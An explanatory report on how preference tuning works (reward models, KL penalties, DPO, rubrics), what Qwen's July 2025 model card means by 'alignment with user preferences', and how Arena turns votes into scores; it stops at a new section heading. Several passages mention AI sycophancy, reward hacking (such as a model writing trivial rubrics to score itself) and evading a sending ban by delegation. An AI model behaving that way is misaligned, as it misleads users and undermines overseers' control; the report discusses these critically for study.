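# Alignment with user preferences in instruction-tuned language models: what it means, how it is measured, and what it may cost in accuracy

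## What does "better alignment with user preferences" mean in a model's release notes?

When developers claim "better alignment with user preferences" in a chat model's release notes, they usually mean that people, or AI models standing in for people, pick the new model's answers more often on requests that have no single correct answer, such as a letter of condolence or career advice. For example, Alibaba's Qwen team announces "markedly better alignment with user preferences in subjective and open-ended tasks" in the model card for its language model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507. The model card, which is the documentation that comes with the model's files, also includes the test scores behind the claim.

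In the model's name, "235B" means it has 235 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and "A22B" means it uses 22 billion of them for any one piece of text. "Instruct" means it answers requests, and "2507" stands for July 2025. Willison (2025), in *Qwen/Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507*, dates the release to 21 July and describes the model as a follow-up to one from April. The April model could either write out its reasoning first or answer at once. The July model only answers at once, which Qwen calls "non-thinking" mode, so the fair comparison is with the April model in that mode.

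People sometimes prefer a wrong answer. For example, a reader who cannot check a date may prefer a fluent reply with an invented date to a plain, correct one. Training a model towards what people like may therefore make it less accurate. To judge whether that happened to Qwen's model, or to any other, we need to know what the developer trained and what the tests measured.

### From base model to assistant

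A language model begins as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text. Qwen3 learned from about 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in 119 languages, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). A base model asked for the capital of France may continue with a second quiz question, because quiz questions often come in lists. Instruction tuning trains it further on requests paired with good answers, so that it replies "Paris". Post-training is the broader term for all training after the base model, including instruction tuning, practice on problems with checkable solutions, and preference tuning, which makes the kinds of answer that people prefer more likely.

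The Qwen Team describes four stages of post-training for the April model. Two developed its reasoning in mathematics and code, a third taught it its two modes, and the last applied reinforcement learning to more than 20 kinds of task. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers and training makes the ones that score well more likely. One aim of the last stage was "preference alignment", which the team defines, for open-ended queries, as improving the model's "helpfulness, engagement, and style" so that the experience is more natural and satisfying.

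That definition doesn't include truth, which shows that Qwen uses the phrase to mean the qualities that make a reader like an answer. The omission doesn't prove that Qwen neglects accuracy, since other parts of the same stage reward correct answers, either by rule or against a reference answer, and the team names accuracy as an aim for tasks in which the model works from retrieved documents.

A finished model can be judged by its win rate and its factual accuracy, and it can do well on one and badly on the other. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's answer to a rival's. If readers see 200 pairs of answers and choose model A's in 130 of them, its win rate is 65%. Factual accuracy is the share of a model's statements or answers that are true, so a short biography with 17 true statements out of 20 scores 85%.

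Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 answers, about 80 should be correct; if only 50 are, the model is overconfident. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users who need correcting, as when a user states that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model praises them instead of correcting the error. None of the 28 rows of scores in Qwen's card measures calibration or sycophancy.

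### The four "Alignment" rows

The card lists four tests under the heading "Alignment". The table compares the July model's scores with those of the April model in non-thinking mode.

| Test | What it tests | What does the scoring | April 2025 | July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Obeying checkable instructions, such as a word limit | A program | 83.2 | 88.7 | +5.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | Answering difficult requests of the kind that users send | An AI judge (GPT-4.1) | 52.0 | 79.2 | +27.2 |
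| Creative Writing v3 | Writing fiction to a prompt | An AI judge | 80.4 | 87.5 | +7.1 |
| WritingBench | Writing for many purposes, practical and literary | An AI judge | 77.0 | 85.2 | +8.2 |

IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2023, consists of about 540 prompts, each with one or more instructions that a short program can check, such as to write at least 300 words, use no commas, mention a given keyword three times, or end with a set phrase. For the April models, the Qwen Team reported the strict score, which counts a prompt as passed only if the model's unedited answer follows every instruction. If the July score was computed the same way, the July model passed about 30 more prompts than its predecessor and failed about a third fewer.

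IFEval checks whether an answer follows instructions such as a word limit, not whether it is true or whether people like it. If a prompt asks for an explanation of vaccines in under 100 words and without commas, a 90-word answer with no commas passes even if it says that vaccines cure infections people already have. The Qwen Team nevertheless lists IFEval among its tests of how well a model "aligns with human preferences", presumably because people like a model that does what they ask. That assumption seems reasonable, but IFEval doesn't test it.

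The remaining three tests rely on AI judges, which are language models that compare or grade the answers of other models. Qwen notes in the card that it used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to produce the Arena-Hard v2 win rates, for reproducibility. So no row in the table reports user votes. The scores show that AI judges rated the July model's writing and answers higher, which is evidence of user preferences only if the judges' ratings predict what people would choose.

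The phrase "markedly better" fits the July model's gains over the April model, especially on Arena-Hard v2. (Scores on that test are win rates against a fixed rival, so the July model's 79.2 is not its win rate against the April model.) Compared with competitors, the July model is markedly better only on Arena-Hard v2, where it leads Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by 79.2 to 66.1. In the same card, Kimi K2 scores slightly higher on IFEval (89.8), Creative Writing v3 (88.1) and WritingBench (86.2). The strength of the claim therefore depends a good deal on one test and one judge.

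That test was also new to Qwen's tables. In its April report, Qwen used the first version of Arena-Hard, on which four leading reasoning models, including Qwen's own, scored between 92.1 and 96.4. Scores that high left little room to show improvement, which may be why Qwen moved to the harder version.

### The jump in factual recall

SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, is an obvious place to check whether the July model became less accurate as it became more likeable. The model's score there rose from 12.2 to 54.3, while GPT-4o, the highest-scoring competitor in the card, has 40.3. On a Chinese counterpart of the test, the score rose from 60.8 to 84.3. The score fell in only one of the card's 28 rows, a coding test called Aider-Polyglot, where it went from 59.6 to 57.3.

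None of this confirms or refutes the worry about accuracy, which concerns what preference tuning does to a model when everything else stays the same. Much else changed in July 2025. Qwen stopped training one model for both modes. Nebius (2025), a cloud company, quotes the team's explanation that it would train the Instruct and Thinking models separately to "get the best quality possible". The amount of text the model can take in at once doubled, from about 128,000 tokens to 262,144. Qwen also lists "substantial gains in long-tail knowledge coverage", meaning knowledge of obscure facts, separately from the improvement in user preference.

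The 42-point rise in the SimpleQA score on the card doesn't show whether preference tuning raised or lowered accuracy. For example, new training on facts could have added 47 points and preference tuning then taken away 5, or the training on facts could have added 37 points and preference tuning another 5.

Separating the two effects requires scores from a single model just before and just after preference tuning, or from two copies that differ only in that tuning. The card has neither. The technical report includes scores for the April base model on 15 benchmarks, but SimpleQA is not among them, and comparing the base model with the finished one would in any case mix the effects of all four stages of post-training. Outsiders cannot use the training data to separate the effects either. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, which relied mainly on the Qwen3 report, gave Alibaba a score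 of 0 for disclosing how it acquires its data.

A rise of 42 points in three months may also be a sign of contamination, meaning that the training data included the test questions or text very close to them. Nobody appears to have published a case against the 54.3 itself, and Qwen does not appear to have responded to the concern. The closest criticism is of a smaller model in the same series, with 30 billion parameters. In *An Improvement, But Q3 30b Still Has Very Little General Knowledge*, a user called phil111 describes running it on a personal test of broad knowledge. It scored 57.1 out of 100, up from 42.3 for the previous version but below the 62.1 of Llama 3.2 3B, a model a tenth of its size. The user judged this to be the level of a model with a SimpleQA score of about 3, and considered contamination a possible explanation if the official score turned out to be much higher.

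One person's private test of a different model is weak evidence about the 235-billion-parameter one. Even in that test, the newer version did better than the older one, which is consistent with the improvement Qwen claims.

There is a sharper discrepancy in the card's score for ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about abstract visual patterns. Qwen reports 41.8, but a commenter on Hacker News pointed out that the team behind the test later measured 11 and that Qwen had not yet explained the gap. This has no direct bearing on SimpleQA, but it is a reason to treat any figure in the card as the developer's own until somebody else has reproduced it.

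### Three meanings of alignment

In release notes, "alignment" means agreement with what users pick when they compare answers, so the word can appear above a creative-writing score. It can also mean agreement with what users intend, or with what they would endorse after reflection. In safety research, it commonly means that a model avoids serious harm and accepts human oversight, including correction and shutdown.

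These meanings can call for different behavior, even with a single email. An employee furious with a manager tells an office assistant to write a blistering message and send it. The company lets the assistant draft emails but forbids it to send them. If the employee compares several assistants in that moment, they will prefer the one that sends the most cutting version. By the next morning, they may wish the assistant had suggested waiting. An assistant that respects oversight leaves the message unsent either way, because the company forbids sending, and does not get around the rule by passing the message to another program.

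The angry email example comes from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, though this report added the rule against sending. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models must go beyond the specific instructions they receive and understand people's intentions and values. The new Spec's five values are to be faithful to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest about what the model knows and does, leave people better able to decide for themselves, and act with care towards those the model affects. In a statement that appears in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI calls faithfulness to intent the foundation.

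OpenAI explains what it means by intent most clearly in the passage about the email, which *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. OpenAI rejects a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" because such a model fails people in situations they did not foresee. It equally rejects a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, because that model replaces the user's judgment with its own. GPT, as the Spec now calls the model, may point out that the user could regret the email, but it may not treat its forecast of that regret as a decision the user has already made.

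User preference has a limited role in this scheme. OpenAI has retired most of its detailed style rules, and the model is now supposed to adapt its style to what people prefer. Objectivity is a stronger default. A user can ask the model to argue one side of a question, but the model should not do so just because it guesses that the user would like to hear that side. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, discusses this rule alongside the growing criticism of chatbots that flatter their users. The distinction also matters for accuracy, since a model can write shorter paragraphs to suit a user without harm, but telling users they are right because they want to hear it can make the answer false.

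According to Mowshowitz, the Spec treats oversight separately, requiring the model to support correction and shutdown, to flag evidence of misalignment, and not to evade a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act. In an earlier explanation of the Spec, OpenAI says it does not simply tell models to do good because benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and it wants models to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even where some people would dislike the result. A model that follows this chain will sometimes give an answer that its user would have voted against.

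This is a target that OpenAI concedes its models do not yet fully reflect. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have clear-cut answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The email example arguably has the same problem, because hardly anyone would mind a model asking "are you sure?". The case is harder when a user has heard the warning, insists, and is still making a mistake. Mowshowitz takes OpenAI's position to be that the human decides in that case.

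A developer can also test how well a model follows a document of this kind. OpenAI reported results on its alignment blog for an earlier version of the Spec, using prompts that covered all the parts about text-only conversation. The later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance. This is also an alignment score, but there is no reason to expect it to rise and fall with a win rate, because it measures how well a model follows written rules, not which answer users prefer.

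### Qwen's claims in 2026

In 2025 Qwen used the sentence about user preferences in its documentation for the whole Qwen3-Instruct-2507 series. Its more recent announcements emphasize other things. Alibaba Cloud's release post for Qwen3.7-Max reports tests of agents, programming and scientific reasoning. For instruction following, it cites IFBench, a newer test similar to IFEval, and reports a score of 79.1, compared with 77.0 for a DeepSeek model. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B in December 2026, and TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as a model for local deployment and coding.

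Qwen may still use the 2025 wording and tests in its model cards, but it has also begun to advertise more direct evidence of user preference. According to Atlas Cloud, a firm that sells access to AI models, Qwen promoted Qwen3.7 in May 2026 with the line "Alibaba #6 in Text, #5 in Vision". Those ranks come from Arena, a public site where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models, so they are based on people's choices, unlike the "Alignment" rows of the 2025 card.

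## How is a model trained towards user preferences?

To train a model towards user preferences, a developer shows it example answers, collects judgments about which of two answers is better, uses those judgments to score answers, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI established this method for general-purpose assistants with InstructGPT, which it built from GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's own, using about 13,000 prompts for the examples and 33,000 for the rankings. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues note that they aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors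 and the researchers, and not to "human values" in general.

Developers still follow this outline but have replaced many of its parts. AI models now supply many of the judgments, some pipelines leave out the separate score, and training often ends with another round of reinforcement learning, this time on problems with checkable answers. For example, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the pipelines of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two open projects of the Allen Institute for AI. Both start with instruction tuning, continue with direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference tuning, and finish with reinforcement learning on checkable problems.

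### Preference pairs

Instruction tuning teaches a model to imitate good answers, but it doesn't show the model which of its own tendencies to drop. Preference pairs show this by giving a chosen answer and a rejected one for the same prompt. Pairs are also easier to produce than good examples, because most people would struggle to write a moving letter of condolence but can tell which of two they would rather receive. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives this as a core reason why preference data works so well.

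Annotators often record how strongly they prefer one answer, for example on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". In its early work on Claude, Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so rules out ties. However, it trained the reward model only on which answer annotators preferred, not on how strongly they preferred it.

The chosen answer doesn't have to be correct. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened and both answers give the wrong year. The annotator picks the clearer one, and training makes answers like it more likely. Lambert points out that a model can still learn from such a pair, but it learns to be clearer and doesn't learn the correct year.

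Pairs of answers work best when they come from the model being trained or a similar one, because a model learns little from a comparison between two answers it would never write. Developers therefore tend to collect pairs in rounds, using each new version of the model to write the answers for the next round. Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

### The reward model

During training, a model writes far more answers than people could judge. A reward model stands in for the annotators by predicting how much they would prefer each answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard mathematics, which begins with the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula assumes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

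P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns a gap of any size into a probability. A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. (Public leaderboards fit the same kind of formula to votes, with one score per model instead of one per answer.)

A reward model is usually a copy of the instruction-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make this loss as small as possible, on average, over all the pairs:

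loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, 0.69 if it scores the two equally, and 1.31 if it scores the rejected answer 1 point higher. Training therefore pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones, most strongly where the order is wrong.

The loss depends only on differences between the rewards of answers to the same prompt, so rewards have no fixed zero. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the model that training should produce. An answer with a reward of 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer with a reward of 2 on another, and no reward threshold marks an answer as true or good enough.

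The formula also assumes that each answer has the same score for everybody. If half the annotators like long answers and half like short ones, the reward model will learn to score long and short answers almost equally, although no annotator is indifferent between them.

### Optimizing against the reward

A developer could now train the model simply to earn as much reward as possible. But a reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those in its training data, and a model that moves far from them can find answers that score well for bad reasons, which researchers call reward hacking. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

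maximize: average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) is the probability that the trained model does. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models are. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's answers, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The KL weight β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β lets the trained model move further from the starting model. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty also keeps the model's answers varied; without it, the model might settle on a single high-scoring answer.

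This objective has an exact solution. The best model multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by a number Z that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the model gives each 50% of the time before training. Answer A has a reward of 1, answer B has a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies A's probability by e², or about 7.4, and B's by 1, so the trained model gives A 88% of the time and B 12%. The objective is then 0.72. Always giving A would earn more reward, but the larger penalty would reduce the objective to 0.65. Leaving the model unchanged would score 0.50.

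Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people prefer A to B 73% of the time, yet the trained model gives A 88% of the time. With β at 1, the model would give A 73% of the time, and with β at 0.1, it would give B less than once in 10,000 answers. Preference tuning can therefore make a model almost always give an answer that only a moderate majority of people prefer. The size of this effect depends on β, which developers often don't publish.

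The starting probabilities matter too. If A had begun at 10% and B at 90%, the same rewards and the same β would have raised A only to 45%. When a model starts with a high probability on one answer, it takes a larger reward gap or a smaller β to make another answer more likely.

Real prompts have far too many possible answers to calculate Z, so developers approximate the solution with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones slightly more likely. This process repeats many times. OpenAI used an algorithm called PPO for InstructGPT. PPO relies on an additional model, often as large as the one being trained, to estimate how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Qwen used for the reasoning stage of its April model, avoids the need for this additional model by comparing several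 answers to the same prompt, as Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If four answers earn 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the results are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so training makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely.

### Direct preference optimization

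DPO reaches the same target without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The solution above gives the model that a given reward would produce. Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO by rearranging that solution to give the reward that would have produced a given model.

1. Take the logarithm of the solution: log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β − log Z.
2. Solve for the reward: r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.
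3. Subtract the rejected answer's reward from the chosen answer's. Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels, and with it the one quantity that nobody could calculate.
4. Put this gap into the reward model's loss:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

The developer can compute every probability in the last line directly from the two models, and so can train on the pairs as they are. In the example with two answers, A rose from 50% to 88% and B fell from 50% to 12%. With β at 0.5, the formula gives a gap of 1, which matches the reward gap that the example started with.

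Each training step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The step is larger when the model ranks the rejected answer above the chosen one, and shrinks as the model gets the order right. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing text and holding a dialogue. But its preference pairs are fixed before training, so they resemble the model's answers less and less as the model changes. The loss also depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. It can therefore decrease while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability then goes to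 answers that nobody has judged.

### Who supplies the judgment

The mathematics is the same whoever picks the winner, so "user preferences" may refer to the choices of quite different judges.

| Source of the signal | Who judges | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators | Contractors who follow the developer's instructions | A choice between answers, often with its strength |
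| Users | Usually the person who asked the question | A choice between two answers, or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one |
| AI feedback | A language model with a prompt from the developer | Ratings or choices, which the developer turns into pairs |
| Written rubrics | The author of the criteria and the AI judge that applies them | A score on each criterion |

Paid annotation is slow and expensive. Lambert estimates that a small contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks. The team will probably discard more of the early batches than the later ones. Large developers can spend millions, and some of the data they buy is never used in a finished model. Developers also tend to keep the data private. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developer has released all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

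User feedback comes from the people the release notes are about. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two answers and asked which they prefer, and many chat services have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one answer without comparing it to another, so it doesn't fit the Bradley–Terry loss, and developers need a method designed for single judgments, such as Kahneman–Tversky optimization. Lambert says that companies differ in whether they train on users' choices or only use them to evaluate models. For Qwen, the public evidence is a line in its chat service's privacy policy, quoted by Stanford CRFM, that allows Alibaba to use "de-identified user content" to improve its AI models. That would permit training on clicks, but it doesn't show that Qwen is trained on them.

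Lambert also mentions a question, inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Separating these roles may help avoid sycophancy, since people tend to like answers that agree with what they have just written. A developer can assign the roles to different people when it pays annotators, but users normally do both.

With AI feedback, a language model replaces the human annotators. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI used GPT-4o to rate answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following when training OLMo 2. However, a judge model can penalize false claims only if it detects that they are false.

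The successor, OLMo 3, relies even less on people. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, OLMo 3's DPO data includes 125,000 pairs in which GPT-4.1 picked both the winner and the loser from the answers of 23 open models. Another 125,000 pairs come from delta learning, which uses no judge and labels pairs by the rule of thumb that a stronger model's answer beats a weaker one's. The remaining 10,000 come from longer conversations.

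*Olmo 3* (2025) explains the appeal of delta learning for the project's reasoning model. Further training to imitate Qwen3 32B's reasoning made the model worse, but the same Qwen answers became useful when the team paired them with even worse ones. The team concluded that the contrast within a pair matters more than the quality of either answer. This may well be an effective way to improve a model, but people made almost none of the choices that Olmo 3's preference tuning treats as preferences.

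Developers can also create pairs automatically when a program can check the answer. In mathematics, a correct solution becomes the chosen answer and an incorrect one the rejected answer. Lambert gives the example of a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer prompts a model once with the letter rule and once without it, then labels the poem written with the rule as chosen. In Lambert's example, that poem also happens to be the better one.

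A rubric is a written list of criteria for a good answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model uses a reference answer to write a rubric for each question, and sorts the criteria into essential facts or safety checks, important reasoning, optional points of style, and common pitfalls. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses rubrics to train models to write research reports. An AI judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4. The average score, weighted by importance and rescaled to 0–1, makes up half of the reward. The other half depends on format, citations and use of search.

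Suppose a user describes chest pain, and the rubric has three criteria: telling the user to call an ambulance (weight 5), explaining the warning signs (weight 3) and being brief (weight 1). The score is the weighted average of the marks on each criterion. A brief answer that tells the user to call an ambulance but gets half marks for explaining the warning signs scores 0.83. A brief answer that explains the signs fully but doesn't mention calling an ambulance still scores 0.44. Weights let a developer make substance count for more than style, but an answer that fails an essential criterion can still get credit for the others.

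Some developers let the model write its own rubric, which creates an opportunity for reward hacking. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns that a model could choose a few trivial criteria and easily satisfy them. The paper's training method therefore also scores each answer against a "golden" rubric that the model did not write.

### How Qwen3 and Kimi K2 combine these signals

Qwen trained its April model towards human preferences late in the process. For the first of four stages, the team selected problems with verified answers or test cases and removed requests for general text because the results were hard to check. In the second stage, it applied reinforcement learning to 3,995 problems that a verifier could mark. In the third, it included creative writing and role-play among the example answers for non-thinking mode and used automatically generated checklists to assess the quality of those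 answers.

The fourth stage, general reinforcement learning, is where preference tuning happened. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes its rewards:

- Rules check whatever a program can check, such as format and some kinds of instruction.
- For queries with a reference answer, an older Qwen model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compares the response with the reference and scores it.
- For queries without a reference answer, a reward model trained on human preference data gives the score. Qwen credits this reward with making the model more engaging and helpful.

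Under this arrangement, a wrong answer to a factual question should lose reward because the judge is given the right answer. A false statement in career advice lowers the reward only if the reward model has learned to penalize such statements. Qwen's April training therefore had the weakest check on truth for the open-ended requests in its claim about user preferences.

Qwen followed common practice in combining rewards this way. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules to reward answers in mathematics and code, and a reward model for questions without a definite answer, such as creative writing. To make the reward model harder to exploit, DeepSeek included in its preference data both the reward and the reasoning that led to it.

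Alibaba doesn't identify the people who provided Qwen's human preference data. Stanford CRFM scored Alibaba 0 for disclosing its sources of human-made data, its instructions to annotators, and their pay and working conditions. The only human annotation Stanford CRFM found in the report was in the first stage, where people checked answers to problems that another Qwen model had consistently failed. Smaller models in the April series, including the 30-billion-parameter one, skipped the four stages and learned to imitate larger Qwen3 models, so any annotator preferences they acquired came through those larger models.

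Moonshot instead had Kimi K2 judge its own answers to open-ended prompts. After instruction tuning, a single phase of reinforcement learning mixed checkable tasks with subjective ones. For the subjective tasks, the model wrote several answers, then acted as a critic and ranked them by comparing them in pairs. People still had some influence on the outcome, because Moonshot prepared the critic with public and in-house preference data and its staff wrote some of the rubrics.

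The critic's core rubrics reward clarity and relevance, fluent and engaging conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. To prevent reward hacking, two stricter rules forbid an answer from opening with praise for the user or the question and from explaining why it is a good answer. Moonshot also keeps updating the critic with results from the tasks with checkable answers, hoping this will make its subjective judgments more reliable.

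Moonshot's training objective has a solution of the same form as the KL-penalized objective's. Moonshot's loss is zero when each answer's probability has changed by a factor of exp((reward − average reward)/τ), where τ plays the role of β. However, the penalty compares the model with its own previous version, so it restrains each step but doesn't directly limit the model's total change from where it began.

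Moonshot concedes that its rubrics may favor answers that sound confident, even on ambiguous or subjective questions. The rules discourage disclaimers and phrases such as "I might be wrong", and they reward a single clear recommendation when a user asks for one. These style rules are deliberate, presumably because people find hedging tiresome, but they may sometimes lead Kimi K2 to overstate its certainty. Moonshot suggests that future rubrics could handle uncertainty better.

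### What Qwen has disclosed about the July model

Qwen has not published the full training method for Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507. Its model card describes the training stages only as "Pretraining & Post-training" and cites the technical report from May, which predates the model's July release. *Qwen3’s Agentic Advance*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, lists the updated training data and methods as undisclosed.

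The article names the reinforcement learning algorithm, group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which Zheng and colleagues developed at Qwen. GRPO limits how much the probability of each token can influence an update, while GSPO applies the limit to the whole answer, because the reward is also given for the whole answer. Zheng and colleagues report that GRPO often made very large models collapse beyond recovery. Models like Qwen3, which use only some of their parts for each token, were especially hard to train because the parts they used kept changing between updates.

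GSPO probably made the July training more stable, but it doesn't explain why users should like the model more. It works with whatever reward the developer supplies, and Zheng and colleagues tested it on mathematics and programming. They leave the KL penalty out of their formulas for brevity, so the paper gives no value of β for the July model.

Qwen must have changed at least one of the four stages, because a model with a single mode doesn't need a stage that combines two. The later *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that also takes images, describes a general reinforcement learning stage that uses both rules and AI judges, which compare answers with a reference. That suggests Qwen kept the broad approach of its April training, but it doesn't show which rewards Qwen used for the July model. Qwen may have collected more human preference data, switched to an AI judge or lowered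 β, and any of these could have contributed to the rise on Arena-Hard v2.

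## How do people's votes become a preference score?

Arena fits a statistical model to all the votes at once and gives each AI model the score that best accounts for how often visitors chose its answers. The site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It became a company in 2025 and changed its name from LMArena to Arena in January 2026. Arena (2026) reported that visitors had cast more than 82 million votes by June 2026.

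According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site also added Qwen's July model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, to its text leaderboard on 1 August 2025, eleven days after the model's release. Qwen therefore made its claim about user preferences before Arena had published any result that could support it.

### From a vote to a rating

A visitor writes a prompt, and LMArena picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labeled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both before voting that A is better, B is better, they tie, or both are bad. LMArena reveals the models' names only after the vote. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but LMArena leaves those votes out of the public rankings because a familiar name could sway the voter.

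Visitors don't pick a winner in nearly a third of these comparisons, which Arena calls battles. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analyzes 128,317 battles from 2024 and 2025. Visitors chose A in 34% of them and B in 35%, declared a tie in 17%, and rejected both answers in 15%.

Arena discards some votes before it calculates scores. It limits how many battles it keeps for the most repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also drops conversations in which the visitor tried to find out which model was answering, for example by asking for its name. Since September 2025, it has also excluded people whose voting patterns are so odd that their votes look arbitrary.

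The remaining votes go into the Bradley–Terry formula, this time with one score for each AI model. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Chatbot Arena*, describe the scores as coefficients in a logistic regression that predicts wins. Each vote is one row of data, with +1 in the column for the model on the left, −1 in the column for the model on the right, and 0 for every other model. The regression finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. On the published scale, which follows the Elo ratings used in chess, the prediction is:

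P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's score − B's score)/400))

A lead of 100 points means A should win about 64% of the time. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and one of 400 gives 91%. A 10-point lead gives 51.4%, which is hard to tell from a coin toss. As with a reward model's scores, only the gaps matter, so a score of 1,400 means nothing without the other models' scores.

Suppose A beats B in 64 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 64 of 100. The regression puts A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C, which predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. A ranking of hundreds of models can therefore include a new one after visitors have compared it with only some of the others. But if visitors compare A with C and choose A only 60% of the time, no three scores can fit all three results exactly, so the regression gives the scores that fit best overall. This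 can happen when C is good at the things A is bad at.

Some models also appear in far more battles than others. Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to common kinds of battles so that the models shown most often don't dominate the result.

In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary chats into battles partway through, and in May it started counting the votes from these battles. It found that visitors favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena kept the votes but added a term to the regression for each bias, so that these biases would not affect the models' scores.

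### Style control

Style control works in the same way. Long answers with headings and bold text tend to win votes, and a developer can make a model write like that without improving the substance. Arena gives the ease of adding such features as one of its reasons for using the Bradley–Terry formula. With style terms, and with scores in the natural units of the function σ, the prediction becomes:

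P(A beats B) = σ(A's score − B's score + γ₁ × length gap + γ₂ × formatting gap + …)

The regression estimates the weights γ from all the battles together. If the longer answer tends to win even after allowing for which models wrote the two answers, γ₁ will be positive, and models that usually write long answers will lose some of their score. Suppose a model leads its rival by 80 points, and the regression attributes 50 of those points to its longer answers. With style control, its lead is 30 points, so it should win about 54% of battles in which the two answers are equally long, instead of the 61% that the uncontrolled score implies.

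Style control can only adjust for features that someone has chosen to measure. A program can easily count words and headings, but flattery and false confidence are harder to measure. Fradkin and colleagues went beyond length and formatting by using a language model to label each answer's tone and whether it hedged assertively or tentatively. But controlling for more features still wouldn't make a preference score a measure of accuracy. If two answers have the same length and layout and one contains an invented date, the style terms don't penalize that answer for the invented date.

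The adjustment can also remove too much. Visitors may prefer a longer answer because it covers a case that the shorter one missed. The regression includes length but not thoroughness, so part of the credit for being thorough goes to the length term. The adjusted score is best read as an estimate of how models would compare if their answers looked alike, which isn't quite the same as comparing their substance.

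The weights are also averages, and the right average depends on the task. Soon after Arena launched its leaderboard for models that search the web, it noticed that style affected votes differently there. In August 2025 it returned that leaderboard to the plain formula while it investigated.

### How precise are the scores?

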